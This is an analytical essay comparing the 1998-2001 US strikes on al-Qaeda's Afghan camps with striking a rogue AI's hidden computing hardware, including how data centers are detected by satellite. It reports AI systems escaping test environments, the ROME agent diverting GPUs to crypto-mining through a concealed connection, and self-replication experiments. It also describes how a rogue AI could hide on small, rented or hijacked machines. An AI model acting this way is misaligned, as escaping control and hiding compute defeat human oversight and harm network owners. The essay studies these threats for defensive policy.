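# Terrorist training camps and hidden computing hardware as targets of forcible denial

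## The argument from Afghanistan and the two kinds of target

From 1996 to 2001, Usama bin Laden's Islamist organization, al-Qaeda, trained fighters at camps in Afghanistan. The Taliban, the movement that ruled most of the country, protected al-Qaeda, and the United States tried to deny it those bases by force, starting with cruise-missile strikes in August 1998. A rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside human control and against the intentions of its developers and users, would need computing hardware as al-Qaeda needed land. One might therefore argue from Afghanistan that the way to stop a rogue AI is to find and destroy its hardware. Whether that would work depends on how similar a training camp and a stock of chips are as targets.

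Al-Qaeda's leaders used the camps in Afghanistan to choose members as well as to train fighters. *The Foundation of the New Terrorism*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, cites a US intelligence estimate that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters went through camps that bin Laden supported between 1996 and the September 2001 attacks. Most of them never joined al-Qaeda. Its leaders selected a few hundred from the thousands of recruits who passed through the camps and the guesthouses around them. Afghanistan was also a sanctuary, a place where a group can live, train and plan because the local authority will not or cannot stop it. Al-Qaeda's members came and went without visas, imported weapons, drove with the license plates of the Afghan defense ministry and brought in money on the state airline. Much of the preparation for an attack could still be done elsewhere. For the August 1998 bombings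 of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, operatives began scouting Nairobi as early as December 1993, when bin Laden was still based in Sudan, and the final teams rented houses and assembled the bombs in East Africa.

### Forcible denial

Forcible denial means using armed force to stop an adversary from using a place or a resource. Destroying a terrorist group's camp with a missile so that nobody can train there is denial. Firing the same missile in retaliation for an earlier attack is punishment, and firing it to persuade the group or its hosts to hold back in future is deterrence. Law enforcement works through the courts, which can try people who have been arrested or order a hosting company to disconnect a customer.

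A single strike can serve several of these purposes at once, which makes its success easy to misjudge. A punitive strike works if it hurts the adversary, but a strike meant as denial works only if the activity stops or shrinks, regardless of how many buildings it destroys. Deterrence, unlike denial, requires an adversary who learns of the threat, believes it and has something to lose. Denial could in principle work even if nobody knows anything about the adversary's motives, which is a large part of its appeal against a rogue AI.

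Governments can also deny a sanctuary without force, as they did in Sudan, where al-Qaeda had its base before Afghanistan. Western governments, Egypt, Jordan and even Libya pressed Sudan to stop sheltering terrorist groups. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions in April 1996, after Sudan refused to hand over suspects in an attempt on the Egyptian president's life. Bin Laden left the next month. The Sudanese government took over his businesses, and many of his followers drifted away. The 9/11 Commission judged him significantly weakened, but by February 1998, after about a year and a half of work in Afghanistan, he had rebuilt his fund-raising and led a stronger organization than before. Losing its base damaged al-Qaeda, but the group recovered once another government let it in.

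### What an AI needs in order to run

A trained AI model is physically a file of numbers, called its weights. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The file does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto chips. Each instance of the model running on hardware is called a running copy.

The chips need enough memory to hold the weights. A model with 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the file) takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one Nvidia H100, a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming card. The most capable models are much larger and need several chips. A running copy also needs electricity, and it needs a network connection to do anything outside its own machine, including sending its weights elsewhere. A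 bomb can destroy chips, power supplies and cables, but it destroys the weights only if it hits every disk that holds them.

Hardware of this kind is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100 chip. Each draws about one kilowatt, including its share of the supporting equipment, so 10,000 draw about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how inspectors might enforce international agreements on AI, covers facilities ranging from 100 H100-equivalents, which fit in a 12-meter container, to 100,000.

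Hidden compute is computing hardware whose existence, or whose use by a rogue AI, is unknown to those who would stop it. The "or" matters, because a building in plain view can qualify. Hidden compute comes in three forms, and most of what one can say about it as a target depends on which form is at issue:

- A large data center, here taken as 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. Its owner, its neighbors and the power company all know that it exists. What stays hidden, in the likelier case, is that some of the work inside belongs to a rogue AI.
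- A small undeclared site, such as a container or a few rooms in a warehouse, with anything from a few dozen to a few thousand H100-equivalents. Here the existence of the site is itself the secret. Somebody must still have bought the chips and plugged them in, knowingly or under false pretenses.
- Rented or hijacked machines scattered among legitimate users. There is no site in this case. The AI rents capacity from cloud companies under a false identity, or breaks into other people's computers and runs there. The owners are unwitting hosts, meaning that they do not know who is using their hardware.

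The line at 10,000 is rough and follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who found that facilities become much harder to detect below about that size. Their analysis covers specialized AI chips and leaves out consumer graphics cards, so it offers little evidence about the scattered form. A research prototype described by Clark in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 467* gives some idea of how that form could work. It is a computer virus that uses AI models to break into machines and then runs those models on the infected machines' graphics chips, so each newly infected machine supplies the computing power for finding the next.

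### The argument in five premises

Reconstructed step by step, the reasoning from Afghanistan to rogue AI goes like this:

1. The threat needs a base.
2. The state that wants to strike can find the base and identify what it is for.
3. It can hit the base before the contents move.
4. Destroying the base sets the threat back for a long time.
5. The striking state can compel the host government, or bypass it, at a tolerable cost.

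If all five premises hold, armed force is a workable way to deny a rogue AI the hardware it runs on. The following sections test each premise on both targets. Where the answer differs among the three forms of hidden compute, they test each form separately.

The consequences of a strike depend on which premise is false. If the attacking state cannot find or identify the base, or the contents have already been moved, the missile hits an empty field or someone else's property. If the damage does not last, the strike may succeed, but the state will have to repeat it, perhaps indefinitely. If the host government is too strong or too valuable to antagonize, even a technically successful strike can do the attacking state more harm than good.

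The conclusion needs all of the premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. If five premises each had an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). Real doubts are unlikely to be independent. A container of chips is harder to find than a large data center and cheaper to replace, so for small sites the premises about finding the base and about lasting damage would tend to fail together. Both premises seem more plausible for a large data center, but the cost of destroying one is much higher.

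The premise that the threat needs a base can mean that it needs some base or that it needs a particular one. On the first reading, it looks like the safest of the premises, and for an AI it seems almost true by definition, since an AI cannot run without hardware. Al-Qaeda depended on Afghanistan more loosely than an AI depends on hardware, as the rented houses in East Africa suggest. The argument requires something closer to the second reading, which does not follow from the first: suitable bases must be scarce, and losing one must be a serious loss. Afghanistan came close to that for al-Qaeda after 1996, when few governments would host the group. Whether chips are similarly scarce for a rogue AI depends on how much computing power it needs and how easily it can rent or steal more.

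### A rogue AI and an operator who breaks the rules

Most writing on strikes against data centers concerns a different adversary, a company or government that develops AI in breach of some rule or in a way that its rivals find intolerable. The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It describes a standoff between states, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. This threat of denial is meant to deter people, and the paper's "rogue actors" are also people, namely terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper treats loss of control over an AI as a separate threat.

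Koopmanschap and Barten also had human violators in mind. They examined whether inspectors could find every facility large enough to break an agreement, but did not say what anyone should do after finding one.

An operator that breaks a rule has an address, employees, investors or a treasury, and usually a government that can answer for it. It wants its data center intact next year, so others can bargain with it. It may also need a very large cluster in one place, because training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running a copy of one. None of this is necessarily true of a rogue AI that already has its weights. It could run on much less hardware, and nobody knows whether threats would affect it. The two cases can overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the danger that a rival state might lose control of its AI as one reason to sabotage that state's project in advance. Such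 a strike would hit a human operator even though the fear is of a rogue AI. People might also knowingly shelter a rogue AI, for money or out of conviction.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at RAND, a US research institute, that showed how much the response to an attack depends on telling the cases apart. Groups that included current and former US officials played the president's senior security advisers in four runs of the same scenario. A cyberattack of unknown origin had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through digital systems worldwide. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, whereas if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted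 to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. These responses were incompatible, and isolating data centers that might be compromised was one of the few steps the players would take in either case. Many thought that an effective response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible because it had spread so far, but this is weak evidence about the real world, since the designers had written the spread into the scenario. The conflict between the responses is stronger evidence because it would arise however far the AI had spread.

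Less has been written about the rogue case itself. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, also from RAND, Vermeer (2025) assumes an AI already distributed around the globe and examines three responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools deployed against it. None of them is a strike on a known building. The analogy with a training camp fails for an AI that is already so dispersed, and the argument from Afghanistan applies, if at all, to an earlier stage, when the AI occupies a few places that someone could list.

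### How hypothetical a rogue AI on hidden hardware is

A search of the public record up to mid-October 2026 found no documented case of an AI sustaining itself on hidden hardware, but it did find incidents and experiments that contain elements of such a case.

AI systems have acted outside their developers' control. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes OpenAI models that left a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Apart from that case, the closest incident involves ROME, an experimental agent built by researchers at a laboratory associated with the Chinese retailer Alibaba. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, ROME diverted graphics chips meant for its own training to mining cryptocurrency and opened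 a concealed connection from an Alibaba cloud machine to an outside address, without being told to do either. The episode is relevant to hidden compute because an AI could use cryptocurrency to pay for rented machines. But ROME ran on its developers' own servers, the cloud company's firewall flagged the activity, and the researchers considered the behavior a side effect of training by trial and reward.

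Researchers have also shown AI models copying themselves under favorable conditions. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a US organization, published a test in which models tried to break into other computers on a controlled network and install working copies of themselves there. Some attempts succeeded. Outside specialists cited in *AI se prvi put uspio sam kopirati na druga računala u testu*, a report in the Croatian newspaper Večernji list, objected that the testers had deliberately left security holes in the machines, and that a transfer of about a hundred gigabytes would attract attention at once on a real network. The objection about size is weaker for small models, which are the source of the latest warning.

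In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that such models might be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as television boxes and smart ovens. According to WAM's *Anthropic warns AI models could soon self-replicate* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps in the company's experiments but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed it in simplified tests from which the researchers had removed some security steps. Anthropic's date, the end of 2026, depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate.

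Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought the warning overblown and detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in it, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thought it reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but cautioned against reading the scenario as a forecast. Anthropic described the scattered form of hidden compute at its weakest, with many small machines, slow replication and no site to strike. The company also suggested that such a replicator might reach the processors in data centers, which would give it far more computing power and put at least part of it in buildings that someone could locate.

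## Attacks on the Afghan training camps, 1998 to 2001

The United States attacked al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan twice. On August 20, 1998, it fired cruise missiles at them, but fighters continued training in Afghanistan afterwards. In October 2001, it went to war against both al-Qaeda and the Taliban, and the camps had closed by the end of the year. Between the two attacks, US officials considered several more strikes but ordered none. Their reasons matter as much to the argument from Afghanistan as the attacks do, because in some cases they held back even though they knew exactly where the target was.

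### The cancelled raid on Tarnak Farms

The first serious plan, which did not involve missiles, targeted Tarnak Farms, where bin Laden mainly lived in 1997. The compound had about 80 concrete or mud-brick buildings behind a ten-foot wall, in isolated desert on the edge of Kandahar's airport. According to *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, CIA officers mapped the entire site and knew which houses belonged to bin Laden's wives and where he was most likely to sleep.

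The officers wanted Afghan tribesmen who worked with the CIA to seize bin Laden there at night. One group would subdue the guards, enter quietly and take him to a spot in the desert. A second group would take him to a landing zone, and a CIA plane would fly him to New York or an Arab capital to face trial. The planners held four full rehearsals between the fall of 1997 and May 1998, the last spread over three time zones.

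Gary Schroen, the lead CIA officer in the field, put the chance of capturing or killing bin Laden at about 40 percent. The agency's Counterterrorist Center told the attorney general and the FBI director that the operation had about a 30 percent chance of success. Both figures were subjective judgments, and they may have used different definitions of success. Schroen's included killing bin Laden, whereas George Tenet, the CIA director, defined success as getting him out of Afghanistan.

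Tenet called off the raid in late May, less than a month before its planned date. He told the Commission that he had decided alone, on the advice of his senior operations officers. The chief of the CIA's bin Laden unit told officers in the field that cabinet-level officials thought the risk to civilians was too high, worried about the tribesmen's safety, and feared that the world would see the raid as an assassination if bin Laden died. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, had also doubted that the tribesmen were dependable and worried that an American court might acquit bin Laden for lack of hard evidence.

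Bin Laden went on using the compound. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* (2004), a Predator, a small drone that sent back live video, twice filmed a tall man in white there in September 2000, and analysts concluded that he was probably bin Laden. The United States had found and mapped the site and identified the people in it more than two years earlier. But it had no method that senior officials were willing to use to reach one man among the families who lived there.

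### The missile strikes of August 20, 1998

After Tenet cancelled the raid, Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, pressed the Pentagon for military options. By early July General Anthony Zinni, who commanded US forces in the region, had submitted a plan to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles at eight camps, including Tarnak Farms. A ship can launch a Tomahawk at a fixed point hundreds of miles away, so no American would have to enter Afghanistan. The plan was ready when al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania on August 7.

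The next day Tenet brought the president's advisers a report that terrorist leaders would soon gather at a camp near Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. He expected several hundred people, including bin Laden. The CIA described the area as effectively a military base, far from any town and full of jihadists, which largely eased concerns about civilian casualties. The advisers quickly agreed to attack.

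The missile strikes were meant mainly to kill bin Laden and his chief lieutenants, but staff at the National Security Council recommended striking whether or not there was firm evidence that the leaders were present. William Cohen, the defense secretary, also wanted to signal that the United States would not tolerate terrorism, according to the 9/11 Commission's *The Military*, an interim staff statement. The missiles were to damage other camps too, so the operation was partly an act of denial, but nobody in the White House planned it chiefly to stop the training.

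Navy ships in the Arabian Sea fired missiles at the camps on August 20, in the same operation that destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Most of the missiles hit their intended targets. Berger told the Commission that, by Tenet's later assessment, they had killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and had probably missed bin Laden by a few hours. No other leader died. The missiles' accuracy helped little because the planners had aimed at a place and relied on a report, by then twelve days old, about who would be there.

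Nobody has established why bin Laden was gone. The missiles had to cross Pakistan, whose military intelligence service backed the Taliban, and some officials in Washington suspected that a Pakistani had passed on a warning. The 9/11 Commission found a report that in July 1999 Hamid Gul, a former head of the Pakistani service, assured Taliban leaders that he would give them three or four hours' notice of another missile launch, as he had "last time." Gul may have been boasting, and bin Laden may have left for reasons of his own, but the missiles are thought to have missed him by about three or four hours.

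One of the missiles went astray and killed several people in a Pakistani village, and President Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister to apologize. Pakistanis also died in one of the camps, where their country's intelligence service had been training fighters for Kashmir.

After the strikes, bin Laden added bodyguards and became harder to find because he changed his sleeping place often and unpredictably. Training continued. In June 1999, for instance, a Jordanian cell that was preparing to attack a hotel in Amman, border crossings and Christian holy sites arranged for four men to go to Afghanistan for further instruction in explosives. The 9/11 Commission gives no count of trainees before and after the strikes, so numbers may have dipped for a while. But they did not fall to zero, and a strike intended as denial would have had to bring them close to zero.

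Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear-weapons laboratory, reached a harsher verdict in *Osama Bin Laden*, a study begun just after the embassy bombings. It concluded that the strikes "did little to help solve the problem" and might prove to have done more harm than good. The harms it listed included a surge of publicity and recruits for bin Laden, and the chance that he would retreat to better-protected bases. The benefits included forcing al-Qaeda to move, rebuild and communicate while American agencies were watching closely. The analysts carefully cataloged what the strikes might have done, but they worked from press reports and did not try to measure any of these effects, so the study is weak evidence of what happened inside the camps.

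### Clarke's plan for repeated strikes

Clarke hoped the August 20 strikes would start a campaign. He drew up a plan called Delenda, after the Roman vow that Carthage must be destroyed. It combined diplomacy, covert action and pressure on al-Qaeda's finances with small missile strikes on the camps, to be repeated whenever information about a target was good enough. Clarke conceded that a single camp might not be worth much, but he warned Berger that the United States would never again get the chance to strike a meeting of terrorist leaders and should not wait for one. He argued that repeated strikes would gradually break up al-Qaeda's infrastructure and show that the August attack had not been a one-off, and that they might persuade the Taliban to give bin Laden up.

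None of the president's senior advisers agreed. Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, did not think the camps were worth very expensive missiles. Cohen told the 9/11 Commission that the camps were primitive and easily built, with "rope ladders," and Shelton called them "jungle gym" camps.

Clinton and Berger worried that every strike that missed bin Laden would raise his standing and bring him recruits. James Steinberg, Berger's deputy, later added that the United States had drawn worldwide criticism for bombing Iraq in December 1998 and Serbia in 1999, and would gain little from bombing Afghanistan as well. Walter Slocombe, a senior Pentagon official, thought the available targets were unpromising and doubted that hitting some of them amounted to a strategy.

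The objection about rope ladders is weaker than it sounds, because the price of a camp's equipment is a poor measure of the camp's value to al-Qaeda as a place to choose its members. The value of a strike depended on how quickly training could resume afterward. Cohen and Shelton were right if it took only a week, but an expensive missile might have been worth the money if the instructors had scattered and recruits had stopped coming. The officials seem to have assumed that training would resume quickly, without testing that assumption.

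Clarke's case also had gaps. The August strikes had not led the Taliban to expel bin Laden, and nothing showed that smaller ones would. In June 1999, when White House staff raised the option of waiting for al-Qaeda's next attack and then retaliating, Clarke pointed out that bin Laden would probably empty his camps first. Regular strikes would have given bin Laden the same reason to empty them. Hitting empty camps would not have killed terrorists, but keeping the camps empty would have partly achieved the aim of stopping the training, at least until al-Qaeda found somewhere safer. The record of the debate contains little sign that anyone weighed the plan in this way.

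US officials continued to consider strikes on the camps in 1999. At the June meeting, according to the 9/11 Commission, Berger noted that 7 to 11 families were living at Tarnak Farms, which could mean 60 to 65 casualties, and that a strike might have only a "slight impact" on bin Laden. In December Clarke proposed hitting the camps in the last week of the year, again without success. That month Ahmed Shah Massoud, leader of the Northern Alliance, the main armed opposition to the Taliban, offered to fire rockets at bin Laden's Derunta training complex. CIA officers feared that encouraging him might breach the US ban on assassination, and the Americans told him not to act without their explicit approval.

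In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed a US destroyer, the *Cole*, in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. The military then drew up a larger option, an air campaign of indefinite length that would also hit the Taliban. Shelton had already observed that the Taliban's government sites were more substantial than the camps and easier to hit. But the CIA had only a "preliminary judgment" that al-Qaeda was responsible, and Clinton told the 9/11 Commission that this was not enough to go to war on. Pentagon officials again objected that the camps were cheap and the missiles expensive. President Bush, who took office in January 2001, did not retaliate either. He later said that an ineffective air strike would have given bin Laden a propaganda victory, and that he had concluded the job needed ground forces.

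### Actionable intelligence and the strikes not ordered

After rejecting strikes on the camps for their own sake, officials looked for a chance to kill bin Laden, who was much harder to locate. A camp stays in place, so a month-old photograph may be good enough to target it. Bin Laden changed houses every few nights, so officials wanted what they called actionable intelligence, meaning precise information about where he would be and how long he would stay. They needed it in advance because a strike took hours.

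The ships that carried the Tomahawks first had to be within range. The president's advisers then had to meet and decide, crews had to prepare the missiles, and the missiles had to fly to Afghanistan. In December 1998 the ships could fire within a few hours of receiving target data. Reports of bin Laden's whereabouts reached Washington every day, but the 9/11 Commission found that he had usually moved on before Tenet or Berger read them. By 2000 Berger was asking for data on bin Laden's "pattern of movements" as well as a verified location, so that he could judge whether bin Laden would stay put.

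#### Kandahar, December 1998

The first good chance came on December 20, 1998, when the CIA learned that bin Laden would spend the night in part of the governor's residence in Kandahar. "Hit him tonight," Schroen advised from the field. The president's advisers held an urgent teleconference. Zinni expected a strike to kill or wound well over 200 bystanders and worried about damage to a nearby mosque. An intelligence officer at the Pentagon estimated half as many casualties and thought the mosque would survive.

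The advisers decided against a strike. Clarke wrote a few weeks later that they had weighed 50 percent confidence in the intelligence against perhaps 300 casualties. Because bystanders would have been hurt whether or not bin Laden was in the building, a series of such strikes at those odds would cause about 600 casualties for each one that hit him (300 ÷ 0.5), even if he never left between the report and the explosion. The chief of the bin Laden unit remembered Tenet telling him that the military was concerned because a few hours had passed since the last sighting. Later intelligence indicated that bin Laden did leave his quarters before the missiles would have arrived. One officer on the Joint Staff knew this and still thought that the United States should have launched the strike.

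#### The desert camp, February 1999

In early February 1999 the CIA located bin Laden beside a hunting camp in the desert south of Kandahar. The camp was far from any city, so the usual objection that a strike might kill civilians hardly applied. But the hunters were visitors from the United Arab Emirates, and satellite images or similar sources showed an official Emirati aircraft nearby.

The military began preparing on February 8. By the next day it had confirmed the position of the large hunting camp, but nobody could pinpoint bin Laden's quarters in the smaller camp beside it. The best chance was to hit the larger camp while he was visiting his hosts there. The tribesmen expected him to be there until at least midmorning on February 11, and Clarke reported that the missiles should be ready that morning.

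No order came, and by February 12 bin Laden had apparently moved on. CIA and defense officials said that policymakers feared killing an Emirati prince. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that the intelligence was dubious and that the CIA seemed to be offering to attack America's best counterterrorism ally in the Gulf. Schroen considered the reporting very reliable and the episode a lost opportunity.

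On March 7 Clarke telephoned an Emirati official to complain about contacts with bin Laden, and within a week the hunters had hurriedly packed up the camp and left. CIA officers were furious, because they had hoped the camp would draw bin Laden back.

#### Kandahar, May 1999

The last chance to strike bin Laden with missiles was probably the best. Over five days and nights in May 1999, agents in Afghanistan reported in detail on his movements in and around Kandahar. One senior officer compared the target to an easy pitch in baseball and fully expected a strike, but again no order came.

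The participants disagree about why. The same officer said he had heard, through Clarke, that Tenet rated the intelligence as no better than 50-50. Tenet recalled a single uncorroborated source, whereas working-level officials spoke of several. The timing also mattered, because faulty intelligence had just led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and the CIA was under heavy criticism.

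Accounts differ on whether doubt about the intelligence or fear of civilian deaths decided these cases. Berger insisted that policymakers never held back because of bystanders when they had good intelligence, but CIA managers told their field officers that bystanders were part of the reason for holding back. The two considerations are hard to separate, because officials will accept fewer deaths when they are less sure that the target is there.

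Zinni told the Commission's staff that a cruise missile strike might kill up to 2,000 innocent Afghans. That was an upper limit for a strike on a populated area, allowing for stray missiles, and it was several times higher than the estimates for the building in Kandahar.

#### Options closer to the target

There were ways to shorten the delay, but all of them required people or aircraft close by. After the December decision the Pentagon considered the AC-130, a heavily armed plane that can fire far more precisely than a salvo of missiles. It could fly only a little over 2,000 miles without refueling, and the rescue aircraft that had to support it had an even shorter range, so both needed bases in the region. Nobody arranged these with Pakistan or another neighbor. American special forces could also have waited inside Afghanistan for bin Laden to appear. In late 1999 the CIA estimated that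 such troops had a 95 percent chance of capturing him if the president sent them, but it put the chance that he would send them at less than 5 percent. Instead of demanding intelligence first, one special-operations commander said, "give me the action, I will give you the intelligence," meaning that forces on the spot could find out what nobody could forecast from Washington.

How closely these episodes apply to computing hardware depends on the attacker's aim. A building full of chips is more like a camp than like bin Laden, since its location does not change overnight. Old information may therefore be enough to destroy the building, but an attacker who wants to catch a particular program while it is running there faces a problem closer to the one at Kandahar.

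### How the camps closed in late 2001

The war that closed the camps began on October 7, 2001, less than four weeks after al-Qaeda's attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States. *Operation Enduring Freedom* (Folse 2022), a US Army history, lists the war's aims as removing the Taliban from power, destroying al-Qaeda, finding bin Laden and keeping terrorists from using Afghanistan as a refuge. Removing the Taliban was the new aim, since in 1998 the United States had attacked camps on the Taliban's territory but left the Taliban alone. Human Rights Watch's *Background* describes the 2001 campaign as one against the Taliban's forces and their foreign allies.

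American aircraft bombed Taliban positions, and small teams of US special forces joined Afghan militias that were already fighting the Taliban and supplied most of the ground troops. The Taliban lost Kandahar, their main stronghold, in early December. The victors tore down al-Qaeda's camps, and the leaders and many of the fighters fled to Pakistan. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2009) described the original objective as destroying al-Qaeda and killing or capturing bin Laden and other senior figures. The campaign fell short of that objective because bin Laden escaped, but it did deny al-Qaeda the camps, at least for as long as the new authorities controlled the territory.

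The bombing that began on October 7, 2001, broke up the army that protected al-Qaeda, so that fairly few Americans and their Afghan allies could take the country. It probably did less against the camps. After the attack on the *Cole*, bin Laden had evacuated his compound near Kandahar's airport and sent his two closest deputies to separate places, although no American strike followed. He probably took similar precautions in the weeks before October 7, in which case many of the bombs that fell on camps hit empty buildings.

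The missile strikes of 1998 could wreck camps, but they left no force on the ground to prevent rebuilding. When the Taliban fell in 2001, al-Qaeda lost the government that had sheltered it. Other armed groups then controlled the sites and could stop anyone who tried to rebuild.

Invading Afghanistan was hardly an option before September 2001. Every official whom the 9/11 Commission asked about it called it almost unthinkable without a provocation like the September 11 attacks. They doubted that the public would support an invasion or that Pakistan would cooperate. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary under Bush, said that Congress would never have agreed to send 10,000 troops.

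The attacks of 1998 and 2001 are hard to compare directly, because the first was a single day of missile strikes and the second combined more than two months of bombing with a ground war and the overthrow of the Taliban government. There is good evidence that the 1998 strike did not end the training and that overthrowing the Taliban did, but almost none about whether a long series of strikes on the camps, without ground troops, would have ended it. Clarke proposed such a campaign and the military planned a larger one after the attack on the *Cole*, but neither Clinton nor Bush tried one.

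## Physical signatures of camps, data centers and smaller hardware

A government that wants to strike a base must first find it. From a distance, it can do so only by the base's signature, meaning physical traces such as heat, power draw or the shape of a building. Detection means noticing that a place differs from its surroundings, while identification is the separate task of establishing who uses it and for what.

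### Camps and large data centers from above

A training camp's signature comes mainly from what people do outdoors. Shooting practice needs a long strip of open ground, usually with a bank of earth behind the targets. An obstacle course is a row of walls, ditches and frames. Several hundred recruits also need tents or huts, vehicle tracks and a place to assemble, and a crowd in open desert is visible in a good photograph. But none of these features is large, and armies and militias build the same things. A walled compound like Tarnak Farms could pass for a village. A camp needs no power line, and its occupants can build most of it quickly and abandon it overnight. The United States still found the camps, as its target list of July 1998 shows.

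A large data center is much harder to overlook. Its chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the operator has to remove continuously. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a research institute's guide to its public database of AI data centers, lists three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. Cooling equipment, usually rectangular units with fans on top, stands around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, mostly diesel, stand in rows along the walls. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid.

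According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a building about the size of a data center with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, the most common lookalike. Analysts need images with pixels of 50 centimeters or finer to make out most of these features, and companies sell such images.

Construction is slow and also leaves a trace. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the largest current projects at just under two years from empty land to operation. The Federation's analyst used freely available images to follow the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May 2024 showed two construction yards, five months before the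 developer, Khazna, announced the project. The day before the announcement, the outline of the site was visible even at ten meters per pixel. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished.

A government that photographs the same place every few weeks has more than a year to work out what is being built there, though nobody could have inferred a data center from two construction yards.

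Once a data center is running, ordinary images reveal little new. The Federation of American Scientists found few visible changes at finished sites apart from parked vehicles, which show only that staff are probably present. Ordinary images of a working camp show more because much of the training happens outdoors. For data centers, thermal images could provide some of the missing information. Epoch AI's researchers sometimes use thermal images taken from drones to establish whether a data center is operating. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, records heat at 3.5 meters per pixel, which is probably fine enough to show useful detail on individual buildings.

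### What the public surveys have found

Epoch AI's *Data Centers* covers 99 sites, which together can supply 15.7 gigawatts to their computing equipment. They range from under 50 megawatts to the 1,246 megawatts of Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten put an earlier version's coverage at 15 percent of the world's AI chips. Some of the growth comes from newly built sites, but much of what the earlier version lacked was apparently unlisted rather than hidden.

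Epoch AI's researchers found most entries by starting from news reports, company statements and existing databases, and then turning to satellite images. After the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they searched images of Madison County, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. Occasionally they find sites they weren't looking for. While searching a business park for a Meta data center, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

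The Federation of American Scientists doubts that images alone would be enough to find data centers. In a study of "hyperscale" sites, meaning those of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, it warns that even these may look too generic for an analyst to find without knowing where to look. This conflicts with Koopmanschap and Barten's view that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts.

Part of the conflict arises because recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. An analyst can often recognize one at a glance, but searching a country requires pictures of all of it, and a recent high-resolution image costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. That expense is a serious obstacle for a research institute but a much smaller one for an intelligence agency with its own satellites. The Federation's author had also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the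 two surveys share much of their method and are not independent evidence.

Large data centers can usually be identified by their cooling equipment, but it is not always visible. Amazon's standard cloud data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI estimates that it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Nothing suggests that Amazon chose the design to hide anything. Epoch AI's researchers expect such buildings to become less practical as operators pack more power into each square meter.

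The method also works outside the United States, at least for known sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of power for computing and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates are based partly on images of the cooling equipment and partly on company disclosures. They are stronger evidence that outsiders can measure a known site in China than that they could have found a secret one.

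### How the signature fades with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 100 megawatts, 10 megawatts, 1 megawatt and 100 kilowatts. The main visible difference between them is how they get rid of heat.

A facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about as large as the Ajman project. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding it would be difficult but not impossible.

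A building for 10,000 chips can be small, about 2,000 square meters, but its operator must remove 10 megawatts of heat. That takes a large plant of water-cooled chillers or an array of cooling towers, which at this scale are tall structures on the ground. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. An array of towers next to a 2,000-square-meter building is therefore odd, even though neither would attract attention separately.

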